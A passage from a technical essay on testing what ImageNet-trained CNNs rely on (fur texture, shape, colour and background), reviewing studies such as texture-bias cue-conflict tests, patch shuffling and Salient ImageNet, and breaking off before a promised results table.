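For fine-grained classes, the size of the drop in confidence matters less than which classes gain the lost confidence. Suppose covering part of a jaguar lowers the network's confidence from 90% to 50%. If "leopard" rises from 5% to 45%, the covered area probably contained what separates the two species. If the lost confidence is spread over all the other classes, covering that area may simply have hidden the cat. A mean over all classes can't distinguish these outcomes.

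Like Sharma's blurring, covering an area removes every cue in it at once, so it can show that the area matters to the prediction but not which cue the network used. The patches also create images unlike those the network trained on, a problem Hesse and colleagues avoided by training on images with missing parts.

### Networks built to mislead

Synthetic images made to activate a unit can also mislead. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations show whatever the builder wants. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an image produced by optimisation. The unit responds normally to photographs, but for any other input the circuit steers the optimisation towards an arbitrary picture. The visualisation of a unit that responds to jaguars could therefore show a teapot.

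VGG-F contains no deliberate trick of this kind, but Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks, which process synthetic visualisations very differently from natural images. A picture that activates a unit strongly may therefore do so through a path in the network that photographs rarely activate. They also proved that visualisation alone can reliably explain only a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

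Average images are safer in this respect because they are made from real photographs. The unit responds normally to each of those photographs, so the circuit would have no effect on the average.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a picture explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to guess how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a feature and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with natural photographs that strongly activate the feature, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the natural photographs.

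These high scores support the practice of looking at the photographs that activate a unit. But one of the two photographs activated the feature strongly and the other very weakly, so a rough idea of the feature was often enough to choose correctly. Someone who believes that a filter responds to "spotted fur" could easily choose a jaguar over a truck without knowing whether the filter responds more strongly to jaguars than to leopards.

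*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gave participants a harder task. They had to choose which of two square patches, each covering a different part of the same photograph, changed a unit's activation more. Participants without any visualisation were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 68%, and other kinds of visualisation, including natural photographs, raised it to 66% or 67%. So people could often tell which photographs activate a unit, but they were much worse at telling which part of a photograph is responsible. The claim that a filter responds to a cougar's nose and mouth is a claim about which part is responsible.

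Neither experiment tested average images. An average image contains strictly less information than the 100 patches it is made from, so showing the patches alongside it would be an easy improvement.

### Where a feature peaks and what sets it off

The patches can mislead as well. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found features that respond most strongly at a part of the image that has little to do with the cause. They studied sparse autoencoder features in CLIP's vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. One feature, which they call "despair", peaked on a patch of floor in the background, but a combination of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture activated it. Someone labelling the feature from its top patches would have missed that cause.

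To find what causes a feature to activate, Han and colleagues traced its activation back to the input patches and ranked them by how much each contributed. They checked the rankings by starting with a blank image, adding patches back in order and measuring how quickly the feature recovered. Adding patches in order of contribution restored the feature much better than adding them in order of activation. Ranking by contribution still helped modestly for features that peaked in the right place.

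Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Misplaced peaks were rare in the first eight layers and more common in later ones, reaching about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

A convolutional filter responds only to what is inside its receptive field. The crops behind the average images cover that whole field, so whatever activated the filter is somewhere in the crop. However, a fifth-layer crop could contain a cat's head, its shoulder and some foliage, and the peak activation doesn't show which of them the filter depends on.

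Averaging the crops adds to the problem by favouring features that line up across them. If a filter responds to rosettes that appear in a different place in each crop, but the cat's dark nose falls near the same spot in each, the average will show a nose. The test Han and colleagues used would work here too. Adding the nose and the rosettes back to a blank crop, one at a time, would show which restores the filter's response.

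## Testing fur pattern, shape and colour by removing them

The average images of cat features contain fur patterns, but only changing the fur can show whether a network relies on them. In a well-known informal test, described in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. CaffeNet classified it as a jaguar (ImageNet class 290). He also tried several commercial image-recognition services, and none recognised the sofa once he turned the picture on its side.

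Khurshudov argues that big cats' outlines vary a lot with pose, while their spots are visible in nearly every photograph. A network can therefore classify them well by adding up matches to small spotted patterns across the image. ImageNet contains very few spotted sofas, so training hardly penalises this shortcut.

The sofa has no head, legs or tail, so spots were apparently enough for the network to classify it as a jaguar. But this is a single photograph, and Khurshudov didn't report how the network classified the same sofa in plain fabric. The result also doesn't show that the network needs spots to recognise a real jaguar, which also has a cat's face and body. Testing that requires removing the spots from images of jaguars.

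### A cat with elephant skin

The most influential experiment on this question sets the cues against each other instead of removing them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The images were made with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one photograph while matching the texture statistics of a second. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, the network ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant".

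The full test covered 16 broad categories, including cat, bird, bear, clock and truck. Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images from these, 80 per category. They converted each network's answer into one of the 16 categories, so "tabby" counted as "cat". Human participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

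| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every image on which the answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference for texture over shape depends on the training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Shape answers made up 81% of its total, against 22% for the standard network. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%.

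According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), distorting the colours of training images, adding noise to them or blurring them reduces a network's preference for texture, while randomly cropping them increases it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to the cue-conflict test. The elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, so the image contains more texture than shape to respond to. The transferred textures include colours and pieces of contour, so an answer counted as "texture" may come from those instead. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

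Their most general objection is that a conflict between cues tests which cue a network prefers, not whether it relies on that cue. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still classify an ordinary photograph correctly without it. The elephant-skinned cat can't show whether the network would recognise a cat with its fur texture smoothed away.

### Removing one cue at a time

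Burgert and colleagues therefore remove cues from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They use two transformations for each kind of cue:

| Cue | Main transformation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into a grid of square patches and shuffle them | Rotate each patch in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Gaussian blur |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Swap the red, green and blue channels at random |

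Patch size determines which kind of shape is lost. A 3 × 3 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into patches about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the animal's outline but may leave its face whole. Burgert and colleagues use this grid to test global shape. They test local shape with a 6 × 6 grid, whose patches are about 37 pixels wide, because it also breaks up many of the animal's parts.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. Near a strong edge, it mostly averages pixels on the same side, whereas ordinary blurring mixes the two sides. The filter therefore smooths away fine detail but keeps strong edges.

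Burgert and colleagues compared 800 photographs before and after each transformation to check that it removed the intended feature. Their texture score measures how much brightness varies within small windows and how much fine detail the image contains. Their shape score measures how well the edges match those in the original. Both scores are 1 for an unchanged image.

| Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
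|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

By these scores, the shuffle removes 82% of the shape, while the bilateral filter removes only 48% of the texture. If accuracy falls more after shuffling than after filtering, part of the reason may be that the shuffle removes more of the feature it targets.

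### ResNet50 and twenty people

Burgert and colleagues' main experiment used 16 broad categories like those of Geirhos and colleagues, with 50 photographs in each. They mostly chose photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph in one randomly chosen version for a fifth of a second. They then picked a category from a list of words instead of icons, or answered "not clear".

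The results are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy with the cue suppressed divided by accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
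| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The standard ResNet50 lost 72% of its accuracy when the small patches were shuffled, but only 20% when the filter smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Shuffling the small patches also reduced people's accuracy the most, but they lost only 24%.

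The figure for local shape depends partly on how the experiment scored answers. The network got credit only if it gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. Under the more usual rule, which takes the highest-scoring category as the answer, its relative accuracy was 0.36 instead of 0.28.

Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the patch borders over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 had a relative accuracy of 0.54 with the borders alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle, so the borders caused about half of the loss. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 0.81 and 0.55, so the borders caused about two fifths of it. Some of the borders' effect may come from losing shape, since they also interrupt real contours, but the missing contours of ears and beaks do not explain the whole drop.

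Training also made a large difference. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape. Its training included images with pasted or erased rectangles, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may have prepared it for broken-up pictures in particular. VGG-F dates from 2014, so the standard ResNet50 is probably the better guide to it, though the study didn't include VGG-F.

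### One thousand classes

In a separate analysis, Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and computed its relative accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes, including the cats. Relative accuracy averaged 0.24 with local shape removed and 0.62 with texture removed. The network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of the classes, more on local shape than on colour in 94.2%, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6%.

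The average without texture is well below the 0.80 from the 16 broad categories, while the average without local shape hardly differs. Finer distinctions probably explain some of the gap, since smoothing a dog's coat leaves it recognisable as a dog but may hide its breed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the 16-category test favoured photographs that were easy for this kind of network.

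The exceptions include zebra, corn, guacamole, spider's web, bookstall and stone wall, which all have unusually low reliance on local shape. Zebra stripes remain visible in a patch 37 pixels wide, and hardly any other class has them. Reliance on local shape is also unusually low for Appenzeller, which Burgert and colleagues mistake for the cheese. ImageNet's Appenzeller is a Swiss dog with several similar-looking relatives. Classes with unusually high reliance on texture include the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the sidewinder rattlesnake, the American alligator and the bolete, a kind of mushroom.

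A class can also look robust to shuffling because the network tends to give that answer for any shuffled image. If the network labelled most images made of shuffled blocks "stone wall", it would get nearly every shuffled photograph of a stone wall right, and the class would seem not to need local shape. Ruling this out would require counting how often shuffled photographs of other classes get the same label.

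Burgert and colleagues give no figures for individual cat species. They also tested Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and report that shuffling reduced performance the most there too, but they show those results only as curves for the whole dataset. A search found no per-class results for ImageNet's cats, so the rest of the argument about jaguars has to depend on what the transformations do to a spotted coat.

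### Rosettes after filtering and shuffling

The 16-category experiment can't settle how a network tells a jaguar from a leopard, because it scores only broad categories such as "cat" and "bird", not species. A network that mistook every robin for a magpie would still be scored as correct for answering "bird".

The bilateral filter may also leave most of a jaguar's coat pattern in place. Burgert and colleagues used a window 12 pixels wide. In the middle of a black spot 20 pixels wide, the window contains only black pixels, so averaging them changes nothing. A network that kept its accuracy on the filtered images could still be relying on spots.

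The filter preserves small marks much less well. Suppose a dark dot three pixels wide lies on a plain light area, and the filter gives pixels of the opposite shade a fifth of the weight it gives pixels of the same shade. A round window centred on the dot holds about 9 dark pixels and 104 light ones. The light pixels have a combined weight of 104 × 0.2 = 20.8, against 9 for the dark ones, so the filter shifts the centre of the dot about 70% of the way to the light shade. It could therefore nearly erase the dots inside a jaguar's rosettes while preserving the rosettes. This might sharply reduce accuracy on jaguars but hardly change accuracy on "cat".

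Shuffling has a different problem, because it leaves some rosettes whole. A mark s pixels wide at a random place in the image has a probability of about (1 − s/37)² of not being cut.

| Width of the mark | Share that stays whole in a 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 75% |
| 10 pixels | 53% |
| 20 pixels | 21% |
| 30 pixels | 4% |

When the whole jaguar is in view, a rosette might be around 10 pixels wide, and about half of the rosettes would stay intact. In a close-up of the flank, nearly all of them would be cut. Tests on jaguars should therefore report results for distant animals and close-ups separately.

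The texture score of 1.00 for shuffled images shows that fine detail is still there, but not that larger patterns are whole, because Burgert and colleagues compute the variation in brightness over windows 11 pixels wide. They also cap the score at 1, so the extra edges from the patch borders can't raise it further.

Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields cover only small patches of the image. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five answers for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. With 9-pixel patches the figure was still 70.0%, so small patches evidently contain a lot of information about the class. But cutting an image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces leaves fewer than 2% of all 33-pixel windows uncut. Shuffling would therefore probably hurt a BagNet's accuracy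 badly, even though a BagNet can't detect an animal's overall outline.

The two studies may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues count any repeating pattern as a texture, even one made of objects, such as bottles side by side. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments, texture is in practice whatever the bilateral filter removes, which is mostly fine surface detail. A coat of bold rosettes counts as texture in the cue-conflict test, but the filter leaves it intact, while the shuffle breaks it up. A network that depended on patterns the size of a rosette would look biased towards texture in the cue-conflict test and reliant on local shape in Burgert and colleagues' experiments.

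### Separate pictures of shape and texture

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds three main criticisms of the cue-conflict test and proposes a replacement, REFINED-BIAS.

Style transfer mixes the cues, often leaving parts of the original contours visible in the transferred texture. It also doesn't control how much of each cue the image contains. In one study, people identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict images but the texture in only 42%.

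A score based on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a "shape bias" of 0.8, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

The test also restricts the labels. If the scoring ignores rabbits, a network whose top answer is "rabbit" and whose next is "cat" gets credit for "cat". Averaged over a range of convolutional networks, accuracy on cue-conflict images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with restricted labels. With all labels allowed, it fell to 4% for shape and 21% for texture.

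Kim and colleagues avoided mixtures by showing each cue alone. For shape, they drew an object's contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. They chose ten groups of classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and collected 300 images for each. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, with every ImageNet label allowed.

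They also replace accuracy with a measure called sensitivity, which gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct label is the network's top answer, the image scores 1. If it comes second, the image scores 1/2, and if it comes tenth, 1/10. The sensitivity is the average over all images. The table sets it beside the cue-conflict results of Geirhos and colleagues for the same three architectures:

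| Network | Shape answers, cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

AlexNet classified images by shape most often of the three networks in the cue-conflict test, but it is the worst of them at recognising shapes shown alone. ResNet-50, which looked strongly biased towards texture, is about equally sensitive to texture and shape. Kim and colleagues found that networks with smaller receptive fields tend to be more sensitive to texture and less sensitive to shape. VGG-F has about the same receptive field as AlexNet and a similar first layer, so its cat features may well depend more on fur than ResNet-50's would.

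The new test also has limits for fine-grained classes. Its shape and texture images come from different classes, so the results don't show which cue matters more for any one animal. The published texture accuracies are averages over all ten groups, so they don't show how often networks recognise cheetah fur on its own. Partial credit is a particular drawback for fine-grained classes, because a network that ranked "leopard" first and "cheetah" second for every patch of cheetah fur would have a sensitivity of 0.5 despite never giving the right answer.

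Kim and colleagues also argue that the suppression experiments don't fully account for low-level texture and still depend on ratios. The criticism about texture fits the problem with bold spots. The one about ratios is weaker, because relative accuracy compares a network with itself on one cue at a time. Relative accuracy can still mislead on its own, since a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 8% to 6% both give 0.75. Burgert and colleagues solve this by also reporting the accuracy on unaltered images.

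### Pushing a network towards shape

*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) reports that as networks came to favour shape more, their accuracy fell further on fine-grained ImageNet classes than on broad ones. This is consistent with fine-grained classes depending on surface detail. For some classes, texture alone was enough for high accuracy.

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network, ResNeXt-50, with a version trained on ImageNet with spread-out filters, which cover a wider area and favour shape. They retrained only the last layer of each network, separately on several small datasets. The version that favours shape scored slightly higher on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but far lower on telling apart dog breeds in 2,400 photographs (45.0% against 71.5%).

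They also tried a milder change, spreading out the standard network's pooling steps but leaving its filters unchanged. This lowered accuracy on the dogs to 58.7%. A network can therefore lose much of its ability to tell breeds apart while remaining good at sketches and silhouettes. The drop doesn't prove that the network identified breeds by their coats, because spreading out the pooling may also damage fine contours, which, like fur, can be only a few pixels wide.

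How much a texture matters should also depend on which classes the network has to tell apart. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) tests this with two tasks. In one, the network must tell pigs from cats, dogs and lions, which are all hairy. In the other, it must tell pigs from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, which are not. The experimenters then weaken the pigs' texture and compare the results on the two tasks. The same design could be used for jaguars, with leopards and cheetahs as the other classes in one task, and cougars and lions in the other. Spots of any kind would distinguish a jaguar from cougars and lions, while only the details of the spots would help distinguish it from leopards and cheetahs.

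### Colour

Removing colour reduced accuracy the least in nearly every network that Burgert and colleagues tested. The standard ResNet50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale images, and people kept almost all of theirs. Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones.

Colour may be more useful for telling apart closely related animals than broad categories suggest. A bird is still recognisable as a bird in greyscale, but a robin's red breast and a blue jay's blue are lost. A snow leopard's grey coat is one of the clearest differences from a leopard's yellow one, so greyscale should matter more for that pair than for jaguars and leopards, which have similar colours. Recognition of roughly a fifth of the 1,000 classes did not depend more on texture than on colour, but the examples that Burgert and colleagues name as unusually dependent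 on colour are objects such as sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots, not animals.

Greyscale removes hue but keeps brightness, so a Siamese cat's dark face still stands out against its pale body. Swapping the red and blue channels replaces the original hue with a wrong one. For example, a yellow-brown patch of a jaguar's coat with red, green and blue values of 200, 160 and 100 becomes light blue, with values of 100, 160 and 200. The spots remain, but no cat has a coat of that colour. A network that ignores hue should still recognise the animal after either change. If a network recognises greyscale jaguars but not blue ones, it probably doesn't need the right colour but treats a wrong one as evidence against the class.

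### Fifty jaguars in greyscale

Suppose we test a network on a single fine-grained class, jaguars, and it correctly classifies 40 of ImageNet's 50 jaguar validation images in colour but only 30 in greyscale. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, so its relative accuracy is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

With only 50 images, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 72% for greyscale and about 67% to 89% for colour. Both figures come from the same photographs, so the overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the drop is due to chance. Counting the photographs whose result changed is more informative. If greyscale turned 12 correct answers into errors and 2 errors into correct answers, a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01). If the counts were 18 and 8, the net loss would still be 10, but the evidence would be much weaker (p ≈ 0.08).

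Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take around 370 images. The cat dataset of Oramas and colleagues has about 1,350 images per class, so an experimenter could set aside enough before training.

The relative accuracy also depends on how one treats guessing. For their comparisons across datasets, Burgert and colleagues subtract the accuracy of random guessing first:

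relative accuracy = (accuracy with the cue removed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1% and the result is still 0.75. With the 13 cats, chance is 7.7% and the result is 0.72. If the network had to choose only between jaguar and leopard, chance would be 50%, and the same fall from 80% to 60% would give (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.33. The network would then have lost two thirds of its ability to tell the two cats apart, compared with a loss of a quarter among 1,000 classes.

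The wrong answers reveal what colour was doing. Here are two possible outcomes for the 50 jaguars:

| Answer | In colour | Greyscale, outcome A | Greyscale, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Leopard | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Anything else | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Both outcomes have a relative accuracy of 0.75. In outcome A, the network still recognises a spotted cat but is worse at identifying the species. In outcome B, it classifies some jaguars as things other than spotted cats, perhaps because greyscale makes it harder to separate the animal from the leaves around it.

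Outcome A does not show whether colour helped the network distinguish the two species. The network may answer "leopard" more often for any spotted cat in greyscale. Running the same test on 50 leopards would show this. Suppose the network gets 40 of them right in colour and 46 in greyscale. Its accuracy over both species then falls only from 80 out of 100 to 76, so most of the apparent reliance on colour was a shift towards answering "leopard". A better measure is the area under the ROC curve for the difference between each photograph's jaguar and leopard scores. This shows how well the network separates the species, regardless of which answer it favours.

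The same procedure would work for fur if the experimenter edited the coat directly instead of filtering the whole image. The experimenter could paint over the dots inside the rosettes with the surrounding colour, and compare this with painting over equally small areas of plain coat. If the network's answer changed from "jaguar" to "leopard" only when the dots were removed, the network would be using the same mark as Panthera's identification key. If nothing changed, the experimenter could replace whole rosettes with solid spots and see whether the answer moved towards "cheetah". The photographs would have to show the flank closely enough for the dots to be visible.

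## Testing reliance on the background

Smoothing, shuffling or greying a photograph of a jaguar changes the leaves behind it as well as its coat, so the experiments on fur, shape and colour can't separate the effect of the animal from that of its surroundings. The background colours in the average images don't show whether a unit relies on the background either, because the unit may ignore a colour that its photographs share. Testing for this reliance requires knowing which pixels belong to the background and changing only those.

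### Sorting features into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, split this work between a network and paid online workers. They trained the network, a ResNet-50, adversarially, which means that they first altered each training image slightly in a way calculated to make the network fail. Researchers call such networks robust, and their internal features tend to be easier for people to interpret than those of ordinary networks. The layer just before the class scores has 2,048 features. For each class, Singla and Feizi kept the five with the highest product of mean activation and class weight.

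The workers saw three kinds of picture for each feature:

- the five images that activated it most strongly, out of those the network assigned to the class
- heatmaps of these images, made by enlarging the feature's activation map
- copies of the images that an optimiser had altered to activate the feature even more, which Singla and Feizi call a feature attack

The feature attack is useful where the heatmap is too coarse. In one example, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and the attack amplifies the wires, so the feature probably responds to them. But the workers seem to have paid little attention to the attacks. They had to give a reason for every answer, and their reasons mention the "highlighted" pictures more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones only 29 times. Where a heatmap covered both an animal and a twig, they may well have assumed that the feature responded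 to the animal.

Five workers judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi counted a feature as core if most workers chose the main object and as spurious if most chose one of the others. Spurious features therefore include wires in front of a cougar as well as the scenery behind it.

In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Under this definition, workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog with hidden legs is still recognisably a dog. In the final version, Singla and Feizi instead asked workers whether the feature was part of the object.

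Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the work to the remaining 768 classes:

| | First study | Both studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features judged | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with a spurious feature | 93 | 357 |

About one feature in eight is spurious. This fraction doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on spurious features, and it probably understates how many there are. In the first study, they were more common among the features ranked fourth and fifth for a class than among those ranked higher, so a longer list per class would likely include more of them.

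### Water birds, tree branches and a cougar

To measure reliance, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the part of the image that a feature highlights. If x is the image, m the feature's mask and z random noise, the altered image is

x + σ · (z ∘ m)

where the mask has values between 0 and 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The mask, as the University of Maryland explains on its page about the dataset, is simply the feature's activation map. With σ = 0.25, people can still see what is in the picture. Singla and Feizi used the 65 training images of the class that activate the feature most, and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 rather than the robust one.

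One feature, number 925, is among the top five for several animals that live in or near water. It apparently responds to water, which Singla and Feizi name as a cue for the drake, the male duck. Noise on the regions it highlights had very different effects:

| Class | Correct answers lost, out of 65 images |
|---|---|
| Drake | 27 |
| Hippopotamus | 18 |
| Black swan | 3 |
| American coot | 2 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 2 |

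In the robust network, this feature ranks first for both the hippopotamus and the merganser, a diving duck. Yet the noise made the ordinary network misclassify 18 more hippopotamus images and only two more merganser images. A feature's rank in the robust network is evidently a poor guide to how much another network's accuracy depends on it.

The feature is also unlikely to help with the fine-grained part of the task. Water may help the network tell a drake from a finch, but it can't help much with telling a drake from a merganser, a coot or a swan. We can't tell from the drops in accuracy whether the network mistook the noisy drake images for mergansers or for something that isn't a bird.

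The network uses the same tree-branch feature to recognize juncos, a kind of small songbird, and titis, a kind of South American monkey. Noise on the branches caused the network to misclassify 6 of 65 junco images and 20 of 65 titi images.

Singla and colleagues give the cougar as an example of a cat class with a spurious object, possibly the wires again. Adding noise to this object lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on cougars from 96.9% to 53.8%. For EfficientNet-B7, a more recent convolutional network, accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 89.2%. So although the average images of Oramas and colleagues show the cougar's nose and mouth, at least some networks may still rely heavily on something else in the picture.

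### Noise on the bird and noise on the water

The most striking case in the first study is the drake, which the ResNet-50 recognised about 95% of the time. Adding noise to one or the other of its two spurious features lowered accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 points, while adding noise to any of its three core features, one of which is the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

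These comparisons are uneven, because the spurious masks are mostly larger. The same σ then adds more noise in total to the water than to the bird. Singla and Feizi noticed this and, for most of their examples, raised σ on the core feature until the total noise was about equal. They report that the trends were similar. For the eight bird classes among the examples, the drops in percentage points were:

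| Class | Core feature, σ = 0.25 | Core feature, equal total noise | Spurious feature, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| Brambling | 1.5 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Oystercatcher | 1.5 | 12.3 | 21.5 |
| Bulbul | 4.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

(The drake has several features of each kind. The table uses the core feature and the spurious feature with the largest drops at σ = 0.25.)

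The description "similar" seems too generous. With equal total noise, the spurious feature still matters more for four of the birds, and the drake remains a convincing case. The core feature matters more for the house finch, coucal and jacamar, and the bulbul's two figures differ by a single image. Singla and Feizi had also chosen these classes because the spurious drop looked large.

Adding the same total noise to both regions also biases the comparison. The bird covers less area than the water, so each of its pixels gets more noise. A fair comparison would need core and spurious regions of equal size.

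Singla and Feizi also averaged accuracy over classes for four ordinary networks, two ResNets and two EfficientNets. At every noise strength they tried, accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the noise was on core or spurious regions. They conclude that none of the four networks significantly distinguishes between core and spurious regions.

### The cue without the bird

Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) regard that result as a weakness of Salient ImageNet. They point out that it made no significant difference to accuracy whether noise was added to core or spurious regions, so the noise test does little to confirm that the features labelled spurious are harmful. Noise did lower accuracy in both cases, but by nearly the same amount. Singla and Feizi take this as evidence that networks use water as readily as feathers, but it could also mean that the test is too coarse to distinguish reliance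 on water from reliance on feathers.

Neuhaus and colleagues propose a different way to find the features and a stronger test of them. Their method, neural PCA, starts from a list, p, of the amounts that the units add to the class score for one photograph. Principal component analysis takes the lists for many photographs of the class and finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles, along which the lists vary most. If p̄ is the average list, the score splits exactly into

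score(p) = score(p̄) + Σ_l (sum of the entries of v_l) · (v_l · (p − p̄))

so each direction has its own contribution, which can stand in for a feature.

Suppose two units both respond to foliage, each adds 2 points to the score on average, and they rise and fall together. The main direction is then about (0.71, 0.71). In a photograph where each unit adds 4 points, this direction raises the score by 1.41 × 2.83 ≈ 4 points above average, while each unit alone raises it by 2. A method that ranks single units might leave both out of its top five, while neural PCA would find them as one strong feature.

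This may be why the method found a spurious feature for the indigo bunting that Salient ImageNet had missed. But the method misses a background that adds the same amount to every photograph of a class, because that constant amount becomes part of the average.

The stronger test uses Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of photographs that show the spurious feature without the object. If a network labels one of these images "indigo bunting", the spurious feature alone was enough to make it misclassify a natural photograph. Adding noise to the background can't show this, because the bird is still in the picture.

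But a cue can be sufficient without being necessary, as with the leopard-print sofa. A network might label an empty background a bunting and still recognise every real bunting in front of a brick wall. An ImageNet classifier also has to choose one of its 1,000 classes, even for a photograph that contains none of them. It may label a picture of twigs as a bird that lives among twigs only because the other classes fit worse. It would help to measure how often the network gives the same answer to other photographs that lack both the bird and the cue.

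### Better masks and a different answer

The larger study by Singla and colleagues mostly overturns the finding that adding noise to core regions has the same effect as adding it to spurious regions. They identify three faults in the earlier comparison: it used different images for the core and spurious tests, the spurious masks were less reliable, and the two kinds of mask could overlap. A mask meant for the background often covered much of the animal.

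In the new version, every test image has at least one core mask. Singla and colleagues merge an image's core masks, enlarge the result so that it covers the object better, and treat everything outside it as spurious. They tested 42 networks on about 227,000 images. The table shows accuracy for some of the convolutional ones:

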